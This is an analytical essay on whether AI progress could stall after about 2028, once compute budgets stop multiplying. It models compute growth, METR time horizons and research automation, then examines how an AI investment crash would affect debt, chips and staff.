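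Independent forecasters had mostly expected less. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The writer Ramez Naam remained sceptical in September 2026, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks had stayed flat while their scores on other tests rose. If he is right, AI is doing more of the work, but mostly on tasks that were not holding research back.

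The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives an example in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a simple model around that figure. In the model, compute doubles every six months, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, and AI makes research ten times as productive by the end of the 18 months. Progress is slow at first, and the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months.

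Gan uses the model to study agreements to pause AI, but it can also give a rough estimate of the effects of a stall. If compute stopped growing at the start, the modelled time would rise from 18 months to about 32. If AI also failed to make research more productive, it would rise to 81 months. In this model, AI's help matters more than growth in compute once compute is scarce. But the tenfold increase in productivity is an assumption, and Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. The model also starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering, so it can't show whether labs will get that far before the inputs run short.

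### How long AI could make up for the missing inputs

AI could replace recruits from other fields for a long time. If a lab's staff growth falls from 1.6-fold to 1.05-fold a year, AI has to make researchers about 52% more productive each year to fill the gap. A one-time 12-fold increase in productivity would cover nearly six years of missing recruits, and a doubling would cover 20 months. Premise 4 may therefore come true without visibly affecting AI progress for several years.

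Chips are much harder to replace. Suppose growth in research compute also falls, from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. With Ho and Whitfill's weights and an elasticity of 1, AI would have to multiply researchers' productivity by ten every year to keep software progress at its old pace. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report would sustain that pace for 13 months. To keep software progress at half its old pace, which would be a slowdown rather than a stall, AI would have to multiply researchers' productivity by 2.2 each year. Anthropic's staff reported faster gains than that between early 2025 and April 2026, but a lab can't rely for long on gains from automating its easiest tasks.

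The outcome depends on whether AI learns to do the remaining tasks before spending stops multiplying, which will probably happen between 2028 and 2030. Extrapolating from Anthropic's data, Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks it could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. On that schedule, AI would be able to do the research before money ran short, and a stall would be unlikely unless a shortage of compute severely limited experiments.

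A straight extrapolation from a few months of data is unreliable, though, because the remaining tasks will be the hardest for AI. If automation levels off at well-specified work, it will be another one-time reallocation, from human labour to AI labour. Progress would look healthy while labs shifted the easy tasks to AI. Once those tasks ran out a few years later, the effects of losing recruits and of slower growth in chips would appear together.

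## How slow progress would be after the scale-up

Suppose all five premises hold. Spending stops multiplying around 2028, the largest training run falls short of general capability, and neither new recruits nor AI systems make up for the missing inputs. Developers would still get more compute every year because chips keep getting cheaper. AI would therefore keep improving, but at roughly a quarter to a third of today's rate, according to the available estimates. That is close to the line between a stall and an ordinary slowdown.

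### Compute on a flat budget

Nesov calculates in *Slowdown After 2028* that the compute of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year while budgets are rising. Once budgets stop rising, it can grow only as fast as the amount of compute a dollar buys, about 1.4-fold a year. The largest training run would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

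The later increase in compute would probably also improve models less. If the amount of text needed keeps growing with the square root of compute, a run 2,000 times as large as the biggest one of 2028 would need about 45 times as much text. Nesov already doubts that developers will have enough text for the 2028 run.

A commenter on his post bases the estimate on chip production instead of budgets. The commenter expects chip makers to keep expanding after an AI boom, with chip production growing 1.3-fold a year and computing power per unit of chip area growing 1.2-fold. The computing power produced would then grow 1.56-fold a year, or 35% of the earlier rate.

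Nesov reached almost the same figure by looking at the dot-com boom. The largest building projects of 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year, three or four times as much. If AI budgets grow as much after 2028, a developer could afford an $840 billion training system in 2050, six times the price of the 2028 system. That would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. He thinks a crash would come first, in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base.

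Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if spending on chips levels off, research does too. Another commenter thought that chip improvement might then drop to almost nothing. The earlier calculation from the industry's history suggests a slower decline, with the rate of improvement taking about 15 years to halve once research effort stops growing. Over several decades this would still slow progress greatly, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 53 years.

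Shulman discussed an even worse case with Patel, in which chip technology stops improving. Manufacturers would make the same designs for many years, spreading development costs over far more chips and saving money through mass production. He guessed that the cost of computing might fall another tenfold before electricity became the limit. A tenfold improvement equals about seven years of growth at 1.4-fold a year.

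| After 2028 | Yearly growth in training compute | Share of the 2022–2028 rate | Next 2,000-fold increase complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat budgets, chips improve as before | 1.4-fold | 27% | about 2050 |
| Chip production or budgets also grow | 1.56-fold | 35% | about 2045 |
| Flat budgets and flat chip research | 1.4-fold, falling to 1.18-fold after 15 years | 27%, falling to 13% | about 2080 |

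If AI progress slows in proportion to compute growth, a stall requires compute to grow by less than 3.55^0.25 ≈ 1.37-fold a year. Nesov's 1.4 is just above that, and 1.56 is well above it. The comparison also depends on the starting rate. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, said training compute was growing about fivefold a year. His colleague Yafah Edelman thought growth had already slowed, because part of it had come from making each training run last longer. Excluding that part, she estimated growth of 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year. A drop to 1.4-fold leaves 21% of the growth if the starting rate is fivefold, but about a third if it is 2.75-fold.

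### How soon the slowdown would show

AI progress would slow some time after budgets level off. A commenter on Nesov's post expected a lag of two or three years, so that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to find data for a much larger cluster and to learn how to use it without ruining the training run, so they would still be getting gains from their last big purchase after they stopped making bigger ones.

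The same commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if every lab had frozen its hiring and its compute in 2025, the rate of algorithmic progress would have taken two or three years to halve. The ideas production function with Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives only ten months. The commenter expected a longer delay because staff who no longer had to prepare for the next, larger cluster could work on getting more out of the current one. No lab has frozen both inputs, so nobody has tested either figure.

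Labs could also soften the slowdown by training for longer. Edelman explained that most large training runs last three to six months because a lab that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, and because a long run holds up the product. The best length therefore depends on how fast chips and algorithms are improving. Suppose a lab wants as much effective compute as possible in a model that it will finish on a fixed date. If the effective compute available to it grows at a logarithmic rate *g* per year, a run of *L* years yields an amount proportional to

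L × e^(−gL)

The exponential accounts for the fact that a longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. The maximum is at *L* = 1/*g*. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, *g* is about 2.5 and the best run lasts about five months, which is within Edelman's range. If *g* fell to a quarter of that, the best run would last about 19 months and yield 1.9 times the effective compute of a five-month run. This increase equals about one year of progress at the slower pace, and a lab can gain it only once.

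Because of these delays, if spending levels off in 2028, the best models may keep improving at nearly the old pace until 2030 or 2031. The two-year test would not show whether progress had stalled until a year or two after that.

### Turning compute growth into progress

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues built a model that estimates how much slower growth in compute would slow the growth of METR's time horizon. The model starts from the observation that, from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon grew at a steady rate, doubling every seven months, and so did the compute OpenAI used for research and training.

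The model also needs two assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, the product of software efficiency A and training compute C. And software progress follows the ideas production function, with experimental compute E as its only input. They don't assume any particular relationship between effective compute and the time horizon, only a smooth one. The growth of the horizon is then

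growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. In the long run, software grows at λ/β times the growth of experimental compute, where λ/β is the return to research effort. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a lab's compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total, and the equation becomes

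growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Tests on open models give an estimate for γ of about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. With λ/β at 0.95, the whole multiplier is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89. That fits OpenAI's record reasonably well, because its compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

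If γ is constant, a log-log graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line for any family of models trained by the same methods, and the lines for different families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. After they allowed each combination of model family and test its own starting level, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation.

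The lines levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the larger ones had too little data for their size. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount needed to reach the same loss, the fit rose to 95%.

The result covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. Neither family had the reasoning training that produced much of the later growth in time horizons, so the test can't show whether that growth also depends on compute.

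### The forecasts for 2029 and after

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025, and extended the final year's growth rate after that. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

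If the earlier trend continued, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2029, compared with 2033 on OpenAI's path. Reaching 80% reliability on these tasks would take seven years longer on OpenAI's path than on the trend.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slowdown. Suppose the horizon's growth falls to a quarter of its old rate at the end of 2028. A milestone that would have been reached at the end of 2029 is then reached at the end of 2032, three years late, and one that would have been reached at the end of 2030 is reached at the end of 2036, six years late. Milestones for the 80% horizon are delayed longer too, because that horizon is shorter and has further to grow when the slowdown begins.

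Whitfill and colleagues tried changing several assumptions. Including human researchers barely changes the forecast, and giving compute the larger weight, as Ho and Whitfill originally did, would change it even less. If compute and hiring slow by the same proportion, the original result holds exactly.

The assumption that training and experiments grow together matters more. When their growth rates differ, the bracket in the equation for the horizon gains an extra term:

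(E's share − λ/β × C's share) × (growth of C − growth of E)

When a tenth of compute goes to training, the first factor is about 0.8. If total compute grew 1.4-fold a year and a lab increased training compute 10% a year faster than experimental compute, the horizon would grow about 12% faster than the simple formula gives. A lab could do this only until training took most of its compute.

Allowing γ to fall as compute grows changes the forecasts most, and it fits the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data slightly better. The one-week horizon then comes seven years late instead of two. If each tenfold increase in compute adds less to the horizon, reaching a given milestone takes more of them, and the extra ones have to come during the slow period. The forecasts in the main text are therefore optimistic about progress after the scale-up if returns to compute are diminishing.

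### How plans and horizons have moved since

OpenAI's plans have grown since September 2025. Whitfill and colleagues used an article whose headline put the company's computing bill at $350 billion, and OpenAI has since committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. The two totals may cover different years, but if OpenAI ends up with twice as much compute as it projected and growth then slows just as much, a multiplier of 0.89 would make the horizon about 1.85 times as long. With each doubling of the horizon taking 28 months instead of seven, every later milestone would arrive about two years sooner.

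Time horizons have moved even more. In February 2026, METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability. A month of work is about 170 hours, so AI was fewer than four doublings from a one-month horizon. It would reach that in about May 2028 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, or in mid-2027 at one every four months, which is roughly the recent rate. Spending is likely to still be multiplying on either date, so most of the forecast four-year delay disappears. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as wide as it was for GPT-5, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability between mid-2028 and early 2030 on the same two trends. A slowdown could still delay that by years.

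The model does not easily explain this acceleration. If growth in the horizon were proportional to growth in compute, compute growth would have had to speed up a great deal after 2024. But Edelman thought that growth in training compute had slowed, and METR ruled out compute growth as the cause of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. The extra progress may have come from reasoning training, which is partly a one-time gain. In that case, the old relationship could return once developers have used up the one-time gain. Or the progress may have come from AI systems helping with the research, which the model leaves out.

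Whitfill and colleagues model software progress as limited only by compute, which rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software fast enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips. They say the model applies only until such a loop begins, if one ever does.

Gan's model of AI restraint gives some idea of what the omission could cost. Its capability index F rises from 0 to 1 in the 18 months that AI takes to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists, while compute doubles every six months. The equation is

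growth of F = θ × e^(ρF) × √(research compute)

The constant θ sets the starting speed, and ρ is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, which gives the model's tenfold gain in research productivity. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year from the start, F would take about 26 months to reach 1. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, the same fall in compute growth would lengthen 18 months to 74 months.

This difference arises partly from AI's help and partly because Gan's equation has no term for ideas becoming harder to find. In the equation, constant research compute would keep F rising at a steady pace forever, even without AI's help. That is too generous, so 26 months is better read as an optimistic bound. But Gan's model assumes premise 5 is false, so the proportional rule is the better guide to what happens if premise 5 holds.

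A long slump also becomes harder to imagine the longer AI's time horizons grow before it starts. If they continued on either trend until the end of 2028, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people between two months and more than two years, depending on the trend. Premise 5 could then hold only if success on METR's tasks were a poor guide to research ability.

### The chance of a breakthrough in each year

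A slowdown would also change how likely general capability is to arrive in any one year. Shulman's argument starts from not knowing how much compute general capability requires. It surely takes more than a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute. Evolution produced human intelligence, so enough compute to repeat all of evolution by brute force would surely suffice. Developers also have shortcuts that evolution lacked, such as gradient descent, which adjusts all of a network's numbers in the direction that reduces its errors. In the 2000s, Shulman spread his probability more or less evenly over the orders of magnitude between these two amounts.

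With belief spread this way, the chance of success in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude developers cover that year. The compute used in AI grew by more than 20 orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2023. A little over half of that growth happened before 2010, so growth since then was about four times as fast as before. Shulman expected the current scale-up to cover about half of what remained. He therefore put about half of his probability on success during the scale-up, and rapid progress in language models made him more confident.

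Suppose that ten orders of magnitude of effective compute remain, and that the threshold for general capability is equally likely to fall in any of them. Developers increase effective compute by one order of magnitude a year for five years, which is close to the present rate, and then by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold.

- During the scale-up, each year covers a tenth of the range and has a 10% chance of success. Five years add up to 50%.
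- Afterwards, each year covers a fiftieth of the range and has a 2% chance. The other half of the range takes 25 years.

These are the chances as seen from the start. Once the first five orders of magnitude have failed, all the probability is on the remaining five, so each has a 20% chance. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the chance of success in the next year is 4%. In the last year of the scale-up, after four failures, it was one in six, or 17%, so the end of the scale-up cuts the yearly chance by about three-quarters. The median wait from that point is 12.5 years.

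This result depends on assuming an even spread, and there are reasons to doubt that assumption. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who have worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI, discuss one in the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. They think of progress as a series of core abilities that developers unlock one at a time. Over about ten years, AI compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI gained a few such abilities, starting with playing complex games. To estimate how far away a transformed economy is, one would ask how many more abilities that transformation requires.

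If general capability needs several missing abilities at once, success during the scale-up is much less likely. Suppose it needs three abilities, and the compute required for each is spread evenly and independently over the ten orders of magnitude. The chance that all three arrive within the first five is 0.5³, or 12.5%, compared with 50% for a single ability. If they don't, the chance of success in the next year is about 1.8% instead of 4%, and the median wait is about 16 years. The abilities probably aren't independent, since better learning would help with many of them, in which case the true figures would lie between those for one ability and those for three independent ones.

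*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a related disagreement between Erdil and Matthew Barnett, another forecaster. Barnett argued that AI had broken through quickly in Go, language and mathematics once researchers found the right approach, and that the ability to act independently over long tasks could be next. Erdil replied that those breakthroughs had come as compute grew by nine orders of magnitude in a decade, and that such growth may not be repeatable. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the same growth would take 45 years.

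Compute might also never be enough without a new idea. Suppose someone thinks this is as likely as ten orders of magnitude being enough. If the first five fail, their belief that compute suffices should drop from a half to a third (0.25 ÷ 0.75), and the chance of success through compute alone falls from 4% to 1.3% a year. Most of their remaining hope then depends on someone finding the missing idea. That could happen at any time, and many more AI researchers would be looking for it in 2030 than in 2015.

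### Published probabilities and arrival dates

Hardly anyone has published a probability for a stall. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, came closest. In *'We could hit a wall'* (Guardian, January 2026), he said there was "a clear possibility" of hitting a wall that nobody foresees and researchers can't quickly get past. He called this "a minority scenario" and unlikely. According to Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Bengio thought continued progress was more likely.

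Bengio's wall is a true stall, since nobody chooses it, but its cause is an unexpected technical problem rather than a shortage of inputs. He gave no figure for how slow progress would be and no time period. His more recent statements are about the danger of rapid progress, as in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* from November 2026.

According to Ma (2026) in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*, Gary Marcus also predicts a wall, but in the race to buy computing power. He compares the companies that own data centres to airlines, which have high costs, many competitors and small profits. His forecast is about spending, and it could come true even if AI keeps improving, just as aircraft kept improving while airlines lost money.

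Most published forecasts give arrival dates instead. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have an exceptional record in forecasting. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In July 2026, the median dates on the forecasting website Metaculus were August 2028 for a weaker standard of general AI and October 2032 for a stronger one.

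We can't tell from these dates whether forecasters expect a stall. A forecaster might choose 2050 because they expect progress to slow sharply in 2029, or because they expect steady progress to take that long to produce AI that can do the last few professions. Nesov's calculation also ends in 2050, but this is a coincidence, because that is his date for the next 2,000-fold increase in compute, not for AGI.

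Forecasts of economic growth are even less direct evidence about the pace of AI progress. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett gives a median of about 20 years or slightly more until the economy grows 30% a year. He is only 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything, and cheap to run, would cause such growth. At 75%, the growth becomes 50% likely only once the AI is two-thirds likely to exist. His median for the AI must therefore be earlier, and a long wait for 30% growth is compatible with no slowdown in AI.

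A forecaster's full range of dates would show whether they expect progress to slow, which the median alone does not. In the example with ten orders of magnitude, the chance of success is 50% after five years, 60% after ten and 70% after fifteen. Someone who expects no slowdown could have the same five-year median but reach 75% after ten years and 88% after fifteen.

Todd's rough probabilities come closer to measuring the chance of a stall because he separates a slowdown that still leads to transformative AI before 2036 from everything else. His 30% for everything else includes lasting stalls, deliberate pauses and steady progress that takes longer than expected, so his probability of a lasting stall must be lower.

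## What would happen to the money, the machines and the staff

Investors would react to disappointment long before anyone could confirm a stall, because share prices and loans depend on what people expect AI to earn years ahead. Many investors had doubts in the autumn of 2026, when AI shares fell, some AI companies had to pay much more to borrow, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed their stock-market listings, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Lenders also began to distinguish between borrowers, and the ones they trust least now would probably fail first in a crash.

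### How a crash would spread

A crash would probably start with the AI labs, since OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to buy far more compute than their present revenue can pay for. If their sales growth slowed, investors would put in less money, and the labs would have to delay or renegotiate those contracts. Cloud companies and data-centre owners have taken out loans that they expect to repay with income from the same contracts, so their lenders would then charge higher interest or refuse to fund the next building.

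Chip orders would fall furthest, because they depend on how fast demand for compute is growing. If customers need 2.2 times as much compute each year as the year before, companies have to add 120% of what they already own. If growth slows to 20%, they need only a sixth as much new compute, even though customers are using more than ever.

Cloud companies and chip makers own stakes in the labs that buy from them. Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund, warns in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that losses could cascade through these circular deals. If a lab fails, a cloud provider that owns part of it loses both a customer and an investment. Some chip makers have also guaranteed their customers' payments, as Broadcom has for Anthropic's leases. Such guarantees reassure lenders while few customers are in trouble, but in a general downturn the chip makers would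 have to pay out just as their own sales fell.

Bond prices show which borrowers worry lenders most. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* carries a Reuters analysis of how much the gap in interest between AI bonds and very safe ones widened in the three months to December 2026.

| Borrower | Rise in extra interest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (median) | 0.15 |
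| Chip makers (median) | 0.30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, a data centre leased to Amazon | 0.61 |
| Data-centre projects (median) | 1.18 |
| Oracle | 1.78 |
| Galaxy's Helios data centre, leased to CoreWeave | 2.90 |
| CoreWeave, bonds without collateral | 5.57 |

CoreWeave rents out AI chips, and its ordinary bonds now yield about 17.5%. It plans to avoid issuing more of them through 2027 and to take loans secured on its Nvidia chips instead, at 7–7.5%. The next of these loans should cover more than 90% of the cost of the equipment, which leaves lenders little protection if chip prices drop. If $1 billion of chips lost half their resale value soon after purchase, a $900 million loan would be secured by only $500 million of chips.

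The largest companies could survive much bigger losses. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will have spent about $1.1 trillion on lasting assets in 2025 and 2026. If half of that turned out to be worthless, they would have to write it down, which means reducing its value in their accounts and reporting a loss of about $570 billion. That is more than the roughly $400 billion in profit they made in 2025, but a write-down uses no cash, and they would stop expanding long before they went bankrupt.

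### Who holds the debt

According to Georgieva, bonds issued by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, have grown from less than 1% to 10% of all new investment-grade corporate bonds in two years. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates the share at 8% for 2026, or more than $305 billion.

Much of what the companies owe does not appear as debt in their accounts. For example, a company that has signed a lease on an unfinished data centre doesn't yet have to record the lease. 虎嗅网's *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, counts $831 billion of such leases at Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, nearly twice their $446 billion of public bonds. A separate company borrowed $27.3 billion for Meta's Hyperion data centre, while Meta recorded an investment of only $2.37 billion. The Bank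 of England puts the hyperscalers' combined debt and commitments above $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

Many of the lenders are ordinary savers who may not know it. Hyperscaler bonds made up about 3% of the main American investment-grade indices in September 2026, and funds tracking those indices have to buy them, as Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026) explains. Private credit funds, which lend money from insurers and pension funds, have financed many of the riskier data centres. Banks have lent less, partly because regulators limit the risks they can take. People in the industry who spoke to 虎嗅网 therefore doubt that AI debt could cause a crisis like the one in 2008.

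The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market is more likely to spread to others. A mild test came in November 2026, when companies in the Nasdaq index lost over $4 trillion of value in a week, according to 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, and some hedge funds made the swings worse by cutting their borrowing. Other markets were hardly affected, and shares regained part of the loss. But no large borrower failed that week, so the episode is little evidence of what would happen if one did.

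### What a crash would cost the economy

The IMF published three AI scenarios in October 2026 without saying which was most likely. In the worst, AI or its profits disappoint, investment falls sharply and share prices plunge. World output would be 1.1% lower by 2028 and US output 1.8% lower, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). The Wall Street Journal's figure, relayed by 凤凰网, is up to 1.3 percentage points off world growth in 2028, which may refer to growth in that one year rather than to the level of output.

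Lost construction alone would not do that much damage at today's scale. If the four big companies halved their planned spending for 2026, they would remove about $360 billion of demand, or 0.3% of world output. The rest of the damage would have to come from households spending less because they feel poorer, more expensive credit, and lost exports in countries such as South Korea. But if the boom continued and spending reached $2.3 trillion in 2028, halving it would directly remove about 1% of world output.

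A year earlier, the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) had modelled only a moderate fall in AI shares, which took 0.4% off world growth. An IMF official told Reuters that even the harsher scenario probably would not cause a global recession. The ordinary economic growth that AI would have to rely on after a crash would therefore slow but continue.

### How long the chips would last

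When a company goes bankrupt, its chips usually pass to new owners intact. An Nvidia H100, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs roughly $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting it out at $2 an hour, a typical price in 2025, would bring in up to $17,500 a year. Rents would have to fall by more than 90% before they no longer covered the electricity. Older chips do less work for the same power, so their owners would switch them off sooner.

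If companies stopped ordering chips, the installed stock would shrink only as chips wore out or became too inefficient to run. The table assumes that all chips last either six years, as Google expects of its servers, or three, as Michael Burry fears. The first two columns of results also assume that, before the halt, companies bought 2.2 times as much compute each year as the year before, which is about as fast as OpenAI's stock of compute grew.

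| Years after orders stop | Six-year life, purchases had been growing | Three-year life, purchases had been growing | Six-year life, purchases had been level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% left | 88% | 83% |
| 2 | 97% | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 91% | none | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | none | 33% |
| 5 | 55% | none | 17% |
| 6 | none | none | none |

Most of the chips would be new because the stock grew fast before the halt. The stock would barely shrink for three years, then collapse in the fifth and sixth years. Real chips would not all fail at the same age, so the decline would be smoother.

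A total halt is also very unlikely. When the telecoms boom ended in 2000, American telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending over three years. If AI companies halved theirs in one year, a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, and chips lasted six years, the companies would still add 38% to their stock of compute while retiring 1%. The stock would shrink in the first year only if they cut spending by more than 98%. So a crash would slow the growth of compute long before it reduced the total amount.

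Anyone who still had money could expand cheaply. A lab that bought a bankrupt rival's data centre for 30% of what it cost to build would gain as much extra compute per dollar as from three and a half years of chip improvement. The buildings and power connections can last 20 years or more, so they would still be useful after the chips were obsolete.

### What the staff would do

A lab spends much less on researchers than on chips. Anthropic's payroll is less than a tenth of its annualised revenue. A lab short of money could keep its best researchers by ordering slightly fewer chips.

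It is less certain that the staff would stay. Much of their pay is in shares, so a crash would cut it even if their employer did nothing. Some would go to Google or Meta, which can pay them from other businesses, and some to start-ups, universities or other industries. They would take unpublished methods with them, which could make research more efficient for a time, since the leading labs now pay separately to discover many of the same things. But a very large training run requires a team with recent practice. If the team disperses for five years, the next lab to try will have to repeat some of its mistakes.

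Fewer students would probably choose computer science, too. After the dot-com crash, the number of new computer science majors at American research universities halved between 2000 and 2005. A similar fall after 2028 would hardly matter at first, because labs would be hiring few people, but it would leave them fewer new graduates to recruit if funding returned in the 2030s.

### A crash without a technical stall

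AI companies could lose funding while their models were still improving quickly. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warned that investment could fall even if AI made businesses more productive, because competition might keep AI companies' profits low. Higher interest rates or a serious cyberattack could also deter lenders.

Such a crash could stall progress by slowing the growth of compute and staff. In Todd's figures, software accounts for 44% of progress, so if compute and staff both stopped growing, overall progress would immediately drop to 44% of its earlier rate. With Ho and Whitfill's estimates, software progress would slow as well, and the overall rate would fall below a quarter of its earlier level after about eight months. The decline could take a few years, because labs would still be learning to use the chips they had just bought. It would also be slower if AI systems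 were doing much of the research.

If spending only halved and then stayed flat, compute would eventually grow as slowly as if budgets had levelled off without a crash. The crash would matter mainly because this slow growth would start sooner. AI systems would be less able to take over the research in 2027 than in 2030, so an early crash would make a lasting stall considerably more likely than a late one.

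### A technical stall without a crash

Models might stop improving while customers continued to find new uses for them. Labs could then save most of what they spend on training and experiments. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic earn less than a third of the revenue needed to pay off the four big companies' investments in 2025 and 2026. If customers' use of existing models raised that revenue by 50% a year, it would reach the required level in three years, before servers that last six years wore out.

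That would be a good outcome for lenders and a poor one for shareholders, who have paid for much faster growth. It also assumes that prices don't fall. Once the best models stop improving, rivals catch up with them and customers can choose the cheapest. Google and Microsoft could survive thin margins because they sell other things, but a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments might not.

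The longer the boom lasts, the harder it gets to avoid a crash. If spending grew 77% a year until 2028 and models then stopped improving, covering the purchases made from 2026 to 2028 would take about $1.6 trillion of revenue a year, more than 12 times what the two labs earn now. A technical stall in 2026 might have been financially manageable, but one at the end of 2028 would probably cause many of the builders to fail unless revenue had already risen severalfold.

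### Earlier collapses

AI research has lost its funding before, in periods called AI winters. The telecoms and self-driving car industries are more recent comparisons.

| Case | Money involved | What failed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI research after 1973 | Small public grants | Funding at most universities | About 10 years |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | About $400 million | Specialised computers found few users | None for this approach |
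| Lisp machines, 1987 | An industry worth about $500 million | Most makers of the machines | None for the product; over 20 years for AI investment |
| American telecoms, about 2000 | Over $500 billion | WorldCom, Global Crossing and many others | 15 years for the Nasdaq index |
| Self-driving cars, about 2022 | About $100 billion | Argo AI, later Cruise's robotaxis | 2–3 years for the leader, Waymo |

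In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI programs which worked on small problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council then cut its support. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme. Lighthill's criticism resembles premise 3, but no single funder could end AI research today as a few officials could then, when the field had almost no customers.

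Japan's government tried to build a new kind of computer, with many processors working in parallel to draw logical conclusions from stored facts. The engineers produced working machines, but ordinary processors improved so fast that few people needed the special machines. Companies also bought Lisp machines to run expert systems, which are programs made of hand-written rules, until cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same software. Today's AI chips are less likely to become obsolete in this way because they do the arithmetic that nearly all neural networks need, so a new kind of network could probably run on them too.

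Chips kept improving through past AI winters because sales of personal computers, and later phones, paid for the research. The neural networks that succeeded in the 2010s ran on graphics chips designed for video games. AI companies are now among the chip makers' biggest customers, so a crash would take away much of the money for better chips. The next generation of researchers could not count on another industry to supply those chips.

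The telecoms boom is the closest precedent in scale. Companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre for internet traffic that they expected to grow even faster than it did, and by 2002 they were using less than 5% of it. Prices collapsed and several of the largest builders went bankrupt, but the internet kept growing, and later companies used the fibre cheaply. AI chips would be less useful to later companies because they don't last for decades as fibre does. Unlike the telecoms companies, which had far more capacity than customers, AI's cloud providers still can't meet demand. According to The Nightly's *AI bubble or boom on the radar for economists*, the IMF thinks AI shares are less overvalued than technology shares were before the dot-com crash because today's companies earn more, but it also warns about their growing debts.

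One patient owner can keep a technology going, as Alphabet has done with self-driving cars. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Alphabet kept funding Waymo, which was giving over 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025. Google could likewise keep funding AI research. But AI models already have paying customers even though they make mistakes and need supervision, whereas a robotaxi earns very little until it can drive without a person.

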